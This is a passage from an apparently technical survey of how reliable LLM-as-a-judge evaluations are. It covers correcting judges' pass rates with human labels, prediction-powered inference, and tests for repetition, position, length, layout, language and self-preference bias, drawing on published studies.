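Across all items, the best judges from the original studies scored below people on every criterion, though the difference on code readability could have been due to chance. Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 were no better overall than the older judges. Disagreement among the human raters doesn't fully explain these results, because the three newer models' alphas were only 0.52 to 0.68 even on summaries where all three people gave the same score for content.

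A single rater may see more than one defensible answer. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, distinguish forced-choice ratings, where the rater has to pick one option, from response-set ratings, where the rater marks every option they consider reasonable.

Suppose raters have to say whether a sarcastic comment is toxic. Most think either answer is reasonable but say "no" when they have to choose. One judge also sees both answers as reasonable but says "yes" when forced to choose, so it is marked wrong. Another judge misses the possible insult, says "no" and is marked right. A test based on forced choices would therefore select the second judge, even though the first would be better for a website that wants to remove anything most people could reasonably call toxic.

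Guerdan and colleagues tested five commercial models as judges of toxicity. The usual method selected a judge that performed as much as 34% worse than the one they selected after allowing for several reasonable answers. They suggest asking raters to select every answer they find reasonable, or adding a "maybe" option and telling raters to use it when both answers are reasonable. Adding more raters who must each pick one answer would not solve the problem, because their choices do not record which other answers they found acceptable.

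### Judges that accept almost everything

An overall agreement figure does not distinguish between accepting invalid outputs and rejecting valid ones. Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) at the National University of Singapore measured the two errors separately in *Beyond Consensus*. They had 14 models write feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students. For example, one student trying to swap two values had written "x, y = x, y", and a model suggested "x, y = y, x". Each of the 14 models then judged all the feedback as valid or invalid. People labelled the feedback from six of the models and found about 7.5% of it invalid.

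The true positive rate is the share of valid outputs that a judge accepts, and the true negative rate is the share of invalid outputs that it rejects. Most of the 14 judges had a true positive rate above 96% but a true negative rate below 25%. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the main exception, rejected 53.5% of the invalid feedback but accepted only 83.8% of the valid feedback. More than a quarter of the invalid feedback was accepted by all 14 judges.

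These judges date from 2025 or earlier, and the study covers only one task. But *Catching One in Five* (2026) reports a similar weakness in a judge that a company used to check conversations with its transaction agents. The judge caught only about a fifth of the failure patterns.

Suppose 900 of 1,000 outputs are valid, and a judge has rates of 96% and 25%:

| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects | Total |
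|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | 864 | 36 | 900 |
| Invalid | 75 | 25 | 100 |
| Total | 939 | 61 | 1,000 |

The judge is right about 889 of the 1,000 outputs, so its accuracy is 0.889. A program that accepted every output would score 0.900. Kappa corrects for the agreement expected by chance, which here is 0.9 × 0.939 + 0.1 × 0.061 = 0.851. The judge's kappa is therefore (0.889 − 0.851) / (1 − 0.851), or about 0.25, while the program's is 0.

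Having several judges vote helps a little. In the Singapore study, a majority vote of the 14 judges caught only 19.2% of invalid feedback. When Jain and colleagues instead rejected any comment that at least four judges rejected, they caught 30.9% and still accepted 95.5% of valid feedback. The largest error in any model's estimated share of valid feedback was 2.8 percentage points with this rule and 4.8 with the majority vote. The researchers had repaired many of the missing or badly formatted verdicts before calculating these figures. Before the repairs, the majority vote's largest error was 14.8 points. They also needed human labels to find that four was the best threshold.

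### Correcting the pass rate

When a judge's two rates are known, its mistakes are predictable and a short calculation can remove their effect on the overall pass rate. Judges accept outputs for two reasons: some are valid and the judge recognises them, and others are invalid but the judge misses the fault. If v is the true share of valid outputs, then:

observed rate = v × true positive rate + (1 − v) × (1 − true negative rate)

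Solving this for v gives the corrected pass rate:

v = (observed rate + true negative rate − 1) / (true positive rate + true negative rate − 1)

In the example, the judge accepts 93.9% of outputs. The corrected rate is (0.939 + 0.25 − 1) / (0.96 + 0.25 − 1) = 0.189 / 0.21 = 0.90, which is the true share. Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978. Lee, Zeng and colleagues recommend it for model judges in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025).

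The raw rate also understates differences between chatbots. If a second chatbot gave valid answers only 80% of the time, this judge would accept 91.8% of its answers, so a real difference of 10 points would look like 2.1. The raw rate is too high in these examples, but with this judge it would be too low for any chatbot whose answers were valid more than about 95% of the time.

Dividing by 0.21 recovers the real difference but also makes random error about 4.8 times larger. With 1,000 outputs, the standard error (the typical size of the random error) is about 0.8 percentage points for the observed rate and 3.6 points after correction. Collecting more verdicts from the judge, which is easy to do, would reduce this error.

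The correction adds much less random error when the judge is more accurate. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to decide whether pairs of comments on scientific papers made similar points. On 164 labelled pairs, the model correctly classified 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. The divisor was therefore 0.84, so the correction made random error only about 1.2 times larger. The researchers then applied it to 65,704 pairs.

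Jain and colleagues extended the same equation to many judges at once. Their 14 judges and 14 feedback-writing models gave 196 observed acceptance rates, which they used to estimate the share of valid feedback from each model and two rates for each judge, 42 unknowns in all. With no human labels, the largest error was 15.8 points, because the method attributed acceptances to good feedback when they were due to lenient judging. Human labels for one model's feedback made the method as accurate as the best voting rule. With labels for five models, the average error on the sixth was 1.2 points. This isn't strictly comparable with the 2.8 points from voting, which is the worst-case error across six models and harder to keep small.

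### The human labels a correction needs

In practice, the two rates are themselves estimates from a limited number of human labels. Lee and colleagues include this uncertainty in the variance of the corrected rate, which is the square of its standard error:

variance = [p(1 − p)/n + v² × s(1 − s)/a + (1 − v)² × t(1 − t)/b] / (s + t − 1)²

Here *p* is the observed rate over *n* verdicts, and *v* is the corrected rate. The true positive rate *s* is measured on *a* outputs that people labelled valid, and the true negative rate *t* on *b* outputs that they labelled invalid. More verdicts from the judge shrink only the first of the three terms in square brackets.

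Suppose people have labelled 200 outputs, 180 of them valid and 20 invalid, and the judge has read 1,000 others. The three terms are about 0.000057, 0.000173 and 0.000094. Dividing their sum by 0.21² and taking the square root gives a standard error of 8.6 points. The human labels alone give an estimate of 180 out of 200, with a standard error of 2.1 points, so with this judge the corrected estimate is less precise than one that ignores its verdicts.

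Lee and colleagues worked out when the corrected judge is more precise than the human labels alone. If the judge's two rates are equal and it can label unlimited outputs, both rates must be at least about 85% when half of the outputs are valid, and at least about 93% when 90% are valid. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena comparisons was good enough, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. The smaller GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on another benchmark, AlpacaEval.

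The formula can also help in choosing which labels to collect. Lee and colleagues suggest starting with about ten valid and ten invalid outputs, estimating the judge's two error rates, and choosing the remaining labels to reduce whichever source of uncertainty is larger. In simulations with 200 labels, this gave narrower intervals than an even split. With an even split, a judge with rates of 90% and 70% that accepted 30% of outputs would need about 200 labels for a 95% interval narrower than 10 points.

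Prediction-powered inference uses the same human labels to correct the judge's acceptance rate on the large set. It adds the human acceptance rate minus the judge's acceptance rate on the labelled set. If people accept 90% of the 200 labelled outputs and the judge accepts 94%, the judge's rate is 4 points too high, so the method lowers its 93.9% on the large set to 89.9%.

A later version, PPI++, adjusts how much the judge counts. As *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) sets it out, the estimate is:

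human rate on labelled set + λ × (judge's rate on large set − judge's rate on labelled set)

The weight λ is chosen to make the estimate as precise as possible. A weight of 1 gives the original method, while with a weight of 0 the estimate uses only the human labels. The table compares standard errors, in percentage points, for the judge in the example and for one that catches 90% of invalid outputs. In both cases, people have labelled 200 outputs and the judge has labelled 1,000 others.

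| Method | Judge catches 25% | Judge catches 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| Corrected pass rate | 8.6 | 2.1 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 2.5 | 1.8 |
| PPI++ with the best weight | 2.1 | 1.5 |

The weak judge barely helps PPI++ but does little harm. With the better judge, PPI++ is as precise as using about twice as many human labels without a judge. If the labelled outputs are a random sample of the outputs that matter, PPI++ is the better choice.

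The corrected pass rate works better than prediction-powered inference when the labelled set has a different share of valid outputs from the full set. Suppose the researchers label equal numbers of valid and invalid outputs to measure both of the judge's rates well. People accept 50% of this set and the judge accepts 85.5%. Prediction-powered inference then subtracts 35.5 points from 93.9% and gets 58.4%, far below the true 90%. The corrected pass rate still gives 90%, because the judge's two rates do not depend on the set's share of valid outputs. For the same reason, a team can in principle reuse the rates when it tests a new model.

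### When correction fails

Reusing the two rates is safe only if the judge makes mistakes as often on the new outputs as it did on the old ones. A better chatbot may make subtler errors that are harder to catch. Suppose 90% of its answers are still valid, but the judge now rejects only 15% of the invalid ones instead of 25%. The observed rate rises to 94.9%, and a correction that still assumes 25% gives 94.8%. The chatbot would seem to have improved by almost five points, although its share of valid answers hasn't changed. The direct way to check for this is to have people label a new sample, which is also necessary when the judge or its prompt changes.

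A judge that accepts 96% of good outputs and rejects 25% of bad ones should accept between 75% and 96% of any large set. If it accepts 97%, the formula puts the share of good outputs at 105%, which is impossible. Random error could explain this in a small set, but in a large one the judge's rates have probably changed. Lee and colleagues cap such results at 100%, which doesn't fix the cause.

The formula becomes unreliable as the sum of the two rates approaches 1. A judge that accepts 80% of valid outputs and 80% of invalid ones is right about 80% of the valid outputs and 20% of the invalid ones, so the divisor is 0 and its verdicts carry no information about quality. When the sum is just above 1, a small error in either rate can change the estimate a lot. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) therefore assumes that the judge does better than random guessing.

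According to *Catching One in Five*, when a judge reports no failures, a user with no human labels cannot put any upper limit on the true failure rate, because the judge may be unable to recognise the failures that occur. The paper also warns against mixing units. Its estimate of one in five is the share of failure patterns caught, while the company's quality figure counted individual turns in a conversation, so the estimate cannot properly be used to correct the quality figure.

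The correction doesn't remove errors in the human labels. Lee and colleagues assume that raters agree or have a fixed way of settling disagreements, and the corrected rate estimates how those raters would have labeled every output. If forcing raters to choose one label hid that many outputs had two defensible labels, the corrected rate will be distorted in the same way, despite its narrow confidence interval.

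Correcting the pass rate also doesn't identify which outputs are valid. In the example with 1,000 outputs, the formula recovers the 90%, but the judge still accepted 75 invalid outputs, and 36 of the 61 it rejected were valid. A company that uses the judge to filter training data would keep the 75 and discard the 36. To reduce these mistakes, it would need a better judge or people to check the outputs.

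## Checking whether verdicts depend on repetition, order, length or language

Researchers can find some of a judge's faults without human labels. If a judge picks a different winner when two answers are swapped, or after another change that should not matter, at least one of the two verdicts is wrong. Such checks can expose a bad judge before anyone spends time grading, and they identify individual verdicts to distrust. They can't show that a judge is right, since a judge that gave every answer the same score would pass most of them.

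### Repeating the same judgment

The simplest check is to send the judge the same prompt again. Language models usually choose each token partly at random, so a judge that only slightly prefers one answer will sometimes pick the other. A setting called temperature controls this randomness, and at 0 the model always takes the most probable token.

In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) ran three open models three times each on the same items. On MT-Bench, the steadiest model, Qwen3-32B, gave the same verdict in all three runs only 61.3% of the time. Krippendorff's alpha between runs was 0.56 for Qwen3-32B and 0.27 for Llama 3.1 70B. The models were steadier when they only had to decide whether a summary was consistent with its article, with alphas from 0.33 to 0.79.

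On the summaries, a majority vote over the three runs was 1.2 to 2.5 points more accurate than a single run. Haldar and Hockenmaier also report that switching off the randomness made the judges 0.2 to 0.7 points less accurate, which is no more than the typical variation between runs. Setting the temperature to 0 therefore seems to reduce accuracy only slightly, though it gives up the gain from voting.

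Even at a temperature of 0, a judge running on a company's servers can give different verdicts on the same answers. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) had four models judge the same answers ten times at this setting, without changing the model versions. On Arena-Hard, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 0.13% of its verdicts and Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed 5% to 10%. A likely cause is that servers process many users' requests together, which slightly alters the rounding in the calculations, but Ayyagari did not test this.

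Such changes affect individual verdicts more than rankings. Gemini 2.5 Pro changed about 5% of its verdicts on two benchmarks, but the same models came top in all ten runs. With the two Claude Sonnet judges, the top three or top five differed in about half of the comparisons between runs. Switching judges made a bigger difference. Ayyagari listed 15 expected results, such as a newer model beating an older one. Twelve held in every run with Gemini 2.5 Pro, but only eight held with every judge.

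In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) measured how many repeats a stable majority needs. Two small OpenAI models compared 29 pairs of good answers 50 times each. A single verdict matched the majority of the 50 in 86.6% of cases. Reaching 90% agreement took three repeats, and 95% took 11. On the 14 easiest questions, three repeats were enough for 95%. On the other 15, reaching 90% took 15 repeats, and even 50 did not reach 95%.

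The difference comes from how consistently the judge picks the same answer. If it picks one answer 90% of the time, a majority of three votes will pick that answer 97% of the time. If it picks the answer only 60% of the time, a majority of three votes will pick it 65% of the time and a majority of 11 will pick it 75% of the time. Reaching 95% takes about 65 votes.

If the answers stay in the same order, fewer repeats are probably needed than Yagubyan found. That experiment shuffled the answers between repeats, so some verdicts changed because of order rather than chance. The main experiment also used a temperature of 1. Lowering it to 0 reduced the share of verdicts that went against the majority from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini.

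Taking a majority of repeated votes reduces random error but doesn't correct mistakes that a judge makes every time. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) tested repeated votes on LLMBar, a set of answer pairs in which the worse answer often has superficial appeal. A single vote from Qwen3-1.7B was right 46.3% of the time, and a majority of five was right 48.2%. Errors in the Qwen3 judges' repeated votes had a correlation of 0.94 to 0.97. By the formula for panels of judges, five votes with a correlation of 0.94 are equivalent to about 1.05 independent votes.

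A practical approach is to judge everything once at a temperature of 0 and then repeat a random sample three to five times. Caching has to be off, or the service may return a saved reply instead of a new one. If the verdicts hardly change, one run is enough. Otherwise, the extra runs should go to the comparisons with split verdicts, and any that stay split are close to ties. Rewording the prompt on the same sample is also useful, because in Yagubyan's test a prompt with the same meaning changed the majority verdict in 5 of 20 cases.

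### Swapping the answers

Suppose a judge compares 100 pairs of answers, each in both orders, and always picks a winner.

| Result over the two orders | Pairs | Wins for the answer shown first |
|---|---|---|
| The same answer wins both times | 70 | 70 |
| Whichever answer comes first wins | 24 | 48 |
| Whichever answer comes second wins | 6 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 118 of 200 |

In 30 of the 100 pairs, the winner depends on the order of the answers, so the flip rate is 30%. Position bias is the distance between the first answer's share of wins and one half, which here is 118/200 − 0.5 = 0.09. It is much lower than the flip rate partly because the six pairs in which the judge chose whichever answer came second cancel out six in which it chose whichever came first. A judge with 15 pairs of each kind would have the same flip rate and no position bias.

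The flip rate shows how many individual verdicts a user should distrust, while position bias shows how far a fixed order would distort the totals. For example, if two chatbots are equally good and split the 70 consistent wins evenly, the one always shown first will win 59 to 41.

The table shows the results of repeating prompts and swapping answers for six of the judges that Norman and colleagues tested. The second column is Krippendorff's alpha between repeated runs on MT-Bench.

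| Judge | Agreement with itself | Flip rate, MT-Bench | Flip rate, JudgeBench | Position bias, MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.992 | 0.189 | 0.367 | 0.192 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.988 | 0.122 | 0.219 | 0.125 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.977 | 0.035 | 0.020 | 0.038 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.958 | 0.038 | 0.022 | 0.004 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.954 | 0.077 | 0.253 | 0.057 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 0.888 | 0.181 | 0.156 | 0.020 |

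Qwen 3 8B gave almost identical verdicts when the same prompt was repeated, but swapping the order of the answers changed more than a third of its verdicts on JudgeBench. A test that only repeated the prompt would have ranked it as the most reliable judge. MiniMax M2.7 changed its verdict almost as often on MT-Bench when the answers were swapped, but it was less consistent between repeats and barely favoured either position, so more of its changes were probably due to chance. Comparing how often verdicts change after a swap with how often they change on plain repetition helps to separate position bias from chance.

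The median flip rate rose from 0.09 on MT-Bench to 0.17 on JudgeBench, where the questions are harder. When a judge can't tell which answer is correct, the order can influence it more. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the two most accurate judges on JudgeBench, flipped less there than on MT-Bench. Yang and colleagues also found that more accurate judges tended to flip less on LLMBar, with a correlation of −0.96 between accuracy and flip rate across eight judges. Better judges still flipped, and MiniMax M2.7 changed 14.7% of its verdicts.

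The position bias figures in the table are less reliable than the flip rates. If a judge always picks a winner, its position bias can't be more than half its flip rate, because each flipped pair gives one position only one extra win in two comparisons. Nine of the 17 judges with both figures exceed this limit, including Qwen 3 8B. Ties might explain this, because a judge that often calls a tie picks the first answer less than half the time even if order has no effect on it. The flip rates are enough to show that Qwen 3 8B's verdicts depend on order, but its position bias of 0.192 may not measure a preference for one position.

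A test with identical answers can miss position bias, because such answers are easy to recognise and call a tie. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, showed five judges the same answer in both positions and found a position bias of 0.04 or less. But when Soumik had GPT-4o judge real MT-Bench pairs in both orders and counted a pair as a tie if the two verdicts disagreed, GPT-4o's share of ties rose from 4% to 21%, which means the order had changed many of its verdicts.

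Counting disagreements as ties is also the usual remedy. On MT-Bench, this raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's agreement with people from 63.5% to 68.2%, while the changes for the other four judges were small enough to be due to chance. On LLMBar, it lowered the accuracy of all five judges by 1.5 to 11.1 percentage points. Every LLMBar pair has a correct winner, so a tie is always wrong. On MT-Bench, people called 24% of the pairs ties. The remedy therefore suits datasets where real ties are common.

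To compare two chatbots overall, a user can judge each pair in both orders and give each chatbot half a win when the verdicts disagree. In the example with 100 pairs, both chatbots then get 50 wins. Judging each pair once in a random order also removes the distortion on average, with half as many judgments but more random error. Neither method makes an individual verdict reliable, so someone choosing training data should discard or recheck the pairs whose verdicts change with the order. A pointwise judge like the library's scores one text at a time, so it has no order to swap.

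### Adding length without adding content

Two studies from 2026 reach different conclusions about length bias. Norman and colleagues found almost none in 21 judges and suggest that it has become a much smaller problem since 2023. Soumik found a preference for longer answers in three of five judges. The choice of models can't explain the difference, because all five of Soumik's judges are among the 21.

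Norman and colleagues showed each judge ordinary pairs of MT-Bench answers in both orders, then calculated the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the difference in the answers' lengths. The highest of the 21 correlations was 0.010, where 0 would mean no linear relationship.

These values are suspiciously low. With about 4,800 verdicts per judge, chance would typically produce a correlation of about 0.014 between unrelated quantities. Longer answers are also sometimes more complete, so even a judge with no length bias might choose them somewhat more often.

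This could be explained by how the researchers coded the verdict, which they do not describe. Suppose answer X is 100 words longer than answer Y, and the judge picks X in both orders. Subtracting the second answer's length from the first's gives +100 when X comes first and −100 when Y does. If the verdict is coded as "first" or "second", it changes along with the length difference, and the correlation shows the preference for length. If it is coded as "X" or "Y", it stays the same while the length difference changes sign. With that coding, the correlation over many such pairs would be 0 even for a judge that always chose the longer answer.

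Soumik built pairs of answers to test whether length affects verdicts. For 50 questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote a short answer, averaging 64 words, and a longer version, averaging 178 words, that was meant to add no new facts. Soumik checked which answer in each pair was longer, then subtracted the share of verdicts for the shorter answer from the share for the longer one. The difference was +0.44 for Llama 3.3 70B, +0.40 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, +0.24 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, −0.04 for GPT-4o and −0.12 for Claude Sonnet 4.

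In an earlier analysis of the same experiment, a coding error mixed up each answer's position with its length, so all the judges appeared to prefer shorter answers. Correcting the error reversed that result for three of them. Soumik also cut 25 thorough answers to about 40% of their length, and every judge preferred the complete version at least 88% of the time. The judges could recognise useful detail, but some also rewarded padding.

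Soumik's conclusion is therefore better supported, although the experiment used only 50 pairs. The standard error of each score can be as high as 0.14, so the bias is clear for Llama and Gemini 2.5 Pro, less certain for Gemini 2.5 Flash and unproven in either direction for the other two. In 16 of the pairs, the version meant to be longer was actually shorter. Yang and colleagues also found length bias when they added harmless padding to answers. Their measure ranged from 0.547 for Qwen3-1.7B to about 0.13 for the MiniMax judges. Length bias has not disappeared, but its size varies a lot between judges.

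### Changing the layout and wording

Layout had a larger effect than length in Soumik's study. The judges compared the same content in plain prose and in Markdown, a simple markup for headings, bullet points and bold text. Four of the five judges strongly preferred Markdown, even after Soumik averaged the results over both orders. The preference was strongest for maths and factual questions and weakest for creative writing.

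Markdown might be easier to read, so two people also compared 30 of the pairs. They chose Markdown 57% of the time. The same four judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time, and GPT-4o chose it 53% of the time. This is weak evidence about readers in general, because one of the two people was Soumik and the two agreed on only 53% of the pairs.

*Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) describes free software from the research organisation RAND that automates checks like these. A model rewrites a set of texts, a person can accept, edit or reject each rewrite, and the judge then assesses them. Rewrites that add blank lines, spaces or indentation, paraphrase the text, or change its length should not change the verdict. The software also repeats the original text. Another test changes the text so that the correct verdict is reversed, for example by making an acceptable response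 break the rules. A judge that gives everything the same verdict will fail this test.

Dev and colleagues tried the software on GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick. The table shows how often the judges' verdicts matched the expected ones, averaged over all four. HarmBench and FORTRESS test whether models give harmful help.

| Test | Student essays, scored 1–6 | HarmBench | FORTRESS |
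|---|---|---|---|
| Original text repeated | 37.5% | 68.2% | 83.3% |
| Layout changed (average of three tests) | 42.5% | 55.6% | 78.3% |
| Text paraphrased | 60.0% | 71.7% | 57.5% |
| Text made longer | 42.5% | 76.7% | 65.0% |
| Correct verdict reversed | not tested | 63.3% | 50.0% |

These figures include the judges' ordinary mistakes and any effect of the rewriting, so the top row is a rough baseline. Compared with it, changing the layout lowered results by about 13 points on HarmBench and 5 on FORTRESS, and made no difference on the essays. Dev and colleagues conclude that layout changes do more damage than wording changes. That fits the essays and HarmBench, but on FORTRESS paraphrasing lowered results by 26 points. Each test used only about ten texts, so one text could change a judge's result by ten points. These results are a reason to run the checks, but they are too imprecise to show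 which judge is best.

The software can also test judges of agents (models that carry out tasks in many steps). Dev and colleagues altered 16 records of agents' actions so that each broke a rule. Claude Opus 4.5, which replaced Sonnet 4.5 in this test, caught 11, and the other three judges caught 14 each. People had to edit 14 of the 16 records before the test, mainly because the model writing them had safety restrictions. Users should therefore read the rewritten texts before trusting the results.

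Judges sometimes give good scores to text that doesn't contain a real answer. *MM-JudgeBias* (Lee, Park and Im, 2026) found that many models that judge images and text gave nearly full marks even when the question or the image was missing.

### Remedies for length and layout bias

Soumik also tested several ways to make judges less biased. The most successful method on MT-Bench combined three changes: the judge reasoned step by step, scored each answer on five criteria, and compared the pair in both orders, with disagreements counted as ties. The table compares this method with a plain prompt. A positive length score means a preference for longer answers.

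| Judge | Length score, plain | Length score, combined | Agreement with people, plain | Agreement with people, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.56 | 65.0% | 69.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.32 | 66.0% | 65.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.36 | 63.5% | 71.0% |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.28 | 65.0% | 65.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.14 | 58.0% | 69.5% |

Agreement with people rose clearly for Claude and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and probably for Llama. But the scores of four of the five judges shifted towards longer answers, and none of the methods reduced length bias in every judge. A prompt can improve a judge's overall agreement with people while making one of its biases worse, so users should measure both with their final prompt.

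Reasoning alone worked better against layout bias than the combined method. On a scale where 1 means always choosing Markdown, it reduced Gemini 2.5 Pro's preference from 0.76 to 0.60 and Claude's from 0.68 to 0.49, while the combined method left both above 0.7. Reasoning alone also raised Claude's accuracy on LLMBar from 74% to 87%.

A strong preference remained even with reasoning, so it is safer to convert all answers to the same layout before judging them. Soumik recommends this but did not test it. If layout matters to readers, the user can score it separately.

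Length is harder to standardise, because cutting an answer may remove content. For rankings, AlpacaEval 2 uses a statistical adjustment to estimate each model's win rate with the effect of length removed. As Ayyagari points out, this changes the win rate but not any individual verdict, so it doesn't help someone using a judge to select training data. That user could choose a judge with little length bias, or compare only answers of similar length.

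### Changing the language

A judge that passes these checks in English may fail them in another language. *BabelJudge* (KC, 2026) tested a compressed version of Qwen2.5-7B in four languages. KC damaged ten good answers in each language in five ways: cutting the end, shuffling sentences, changing numbers, removing names or repeating sentences as padding. The original should always win, so the correct verdict is known without human labels. The judge compared every pair in both orders, giving 200 verdicts per language.

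| Language | Chose the original, excluding ties | Same verdict in both orders | Chose the padded answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 81.5% | 63% | 7.5% |
| Hindi | 83.5% | 67% | 25.0% |
| Arabic | 77.0% | 64% | 17.5% |
| Swahili | 66.0% | 48% | 17.5% |

In Swahili, swapping the order of the answers changed more than half of the verdicts. Most of the changes cancelled out, since the original's win rate differed by only 8 points between the two orders. KC concludes that order mattered more than quality, but the judge seems to have been unable to tell many of the answers apart, rather than strongly favoring one position. Showing each pair in both orders would identify those cases but would not make the judge better at telling the answers apart.

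KC also combined accuracy, consistency and bias into one reliability score, which was 0.714 in Hindi and 0.550 in Swahili. The Swahili score is 16 points (23%) lower, which the paper mistakenly describes as a gap of 23 points.

The study is too small to rank the languages precisely. For padding, for example, the counts are 3 out of 40 verdicts in English and 10 out of 40 in Hindi. The test also may not be equally hard in each language, because one kind of damage removes capitalised words, and Hindi and Arabic have no capital letters. The weak result in Swahili is the clearest finding, but it applies to one small judge.

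Anyone using a judge in several languages should run the checks and collect human labels separately for each language. If a judge fails, KC suggests using a stronger judge, human graders or a majority vote of several judges. The library could build a similar test by translating its staff's reference answers, removing one fact from each answer and checking that the judge's score falls.

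## Testing for preferences the judge does not state

A researcher can swap the order of two answers or change their layout without changing their content. Authorship is harder to test, because a different author writes a different text. If GPT-4 ranks its own answers first, it may be favouring them because they are its own, or they may be the best. The ranking shows self-preference only if the quality of the answers does not explain it.

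### Why a judge that chooses itself may be right

Suppose models A and B answer the same maths problems, and on 40 of them exactly one model is right. A is right on 30 of these and B on 10. If A then judges the answers to these 40 problems without making a mistake, it will choose its own answer 75% of the time. Any other perfect judge would reach the same verdicts, so this percentage is not evidence that A favours its own answers.

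Questions with checkable answers can show whether a model prefers its own answers only when they are correct. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, had 11 open models compare their own answers in maths, general knowledge and coding with those of seven other models. They looked at the pairs in which exactly one answer was correct. When Qwen2.5-72B chose its own maths answer, that answer was correct 97% of the time. But when its own answer was wrong, it still chose it 86% of the time. Both figures can be high because Qwen seldom failed a problem that the other model solved.

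Open-ended tasks need some other measure of quality. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) uses "gold" judgments as a stand-in for quality and subtracts them from the scores a judge gives its own answers. A judge that gives its own answer an 8 when the gold score is 7 has a self-preference of one point. The gold judgments came from other models, so they may have biases too.

### The link with self-recognition

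A judge might favour its own text because it recognises the text as its own. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, tested this with GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, using summaries of 2,000 news articles. They showed each model its own summary beside one by a person or another model, and asked either which was better or which it had written. GPT-4 picked out its own summary 73.5% of the time, compared with 50% expected from guessing.

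The models also tended to prefer their own summaries. This can be checked without human ratings, which the researchers did not have. When two models compare their summaries head-to-head and agree about quality, the shares of votes they give their own summaries must add up to 1. For every pair of models, the shares added up to more than 1, so at least one model in each pair favoured its own summaries.

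Panickssery and colleagues then trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own summaries. Training on 500 articles raised accuracy above 90%, and the better a model became at recognising its summaries, the more strongly it preferred them. The researchers also labelled each summary with its author and then swapped the labels. On one of the two sets of articles, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 preferred whichever summary had their name on it. Swapping the labels made no clear difference on the other set or for Llama 2. These results suggest that recognition can cause self-preference, but the researchers acknowledge that the correlation does not prove it.

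### Comparing a judge's mistakes with another model's

A judge that got a problem wrong may choose its own wrong answer simply because it still can't solve the problem. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, controlled for this by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. If a judge chooses its own wrong answers over correct ones 60% of the time, and other models' wrong answers 45% of the time, only the 15-point difference can be self-preference.

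In reruns of four earlier studies, this control removed an average of 89.6% of the measured preference. Some of the larger models still favoured themselves by a wide margin. On general-knowledge questions, Llama 3.3 70B chose its own wrong answers 65.4% of the time, 23.3 percentage points more often than it chose other models' wrong answers. The smaller Llama 3.2 3B chose its own wrong answers 12.6 points less often than other models'.

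The 89.6% figure can therefore make the remaining bias look smaller than it is. It averages percentage reductions across models and datasets, and it counts a preference that turned negative as a reduction of more than 100%. The original measure also included guessing, since a judge choosing at random would pick its own wrong answer half the time. The remaining difference in points better shows how biased a particular judge is.

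The control also casts doubt on the 2024 results for models without extra training. Roytburg and colleagues used GPT-5 to decide which summaries were worse. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 chose their own losing summaries about half the time, but they chose other models' losing summaries 18 to 23 percentage points more often. But each test used only 59 to 173 summaries, and two summaries that lose to the same rival may not be equally bad.

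The same control weakens the case for reducing self-preference by having judges reason before the verdict. Chen and colleagues found that long reasoning made judges less likely to choose their own wrong answers. With the control in place, asking for reasoning helped some judges but seemed to increase self-preference in the Qwen models.

### Comparing different judges on the same text

Researchers can also control for quality by keeping the text fixed and changing the judge. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, answer 620 questions from practising US doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers, shown in random order without names. For each answer, the researchers subtracted the rank given by the model that wrote it from the average rank given by the other seven. If a model ranks its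 own answer second and the others rank it 3.5 on average, the difference is 1.5 places.

The average difference was 1.22 places, and it was positive for all eight judges. Part of this difference comes from the other judges, because a judge that moves its own answer up pushes the other answers down. If all eight did this equally, each would be raising its own answer by about 1.07 places. The average difference was smaller in simulated consultations with patients, at 0.53 to 0.62 places.

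This method shows that a judge rates its own answers more highly than other judges do, but not why. A judge that favors thorough answers will probably write them and rank them first. Or a judge may occasionally be right about a medical fact that the others have missed.

The choice of comparison can change which judge looks biased. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) studied four families of open models. Each model compared text from its own family with text from the other families, but never judged its own text. The table shows the share of comparisons that each judge awarded to each family's answers, counting a tie as half a win. The usual score is a judge's support for its own family minus its support for the others.

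| Family that wrote the answers | Support from its own family's judge | Average support from the other judges | Difference | Usual score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| Gemma 2 | 0.54 | 0.46 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
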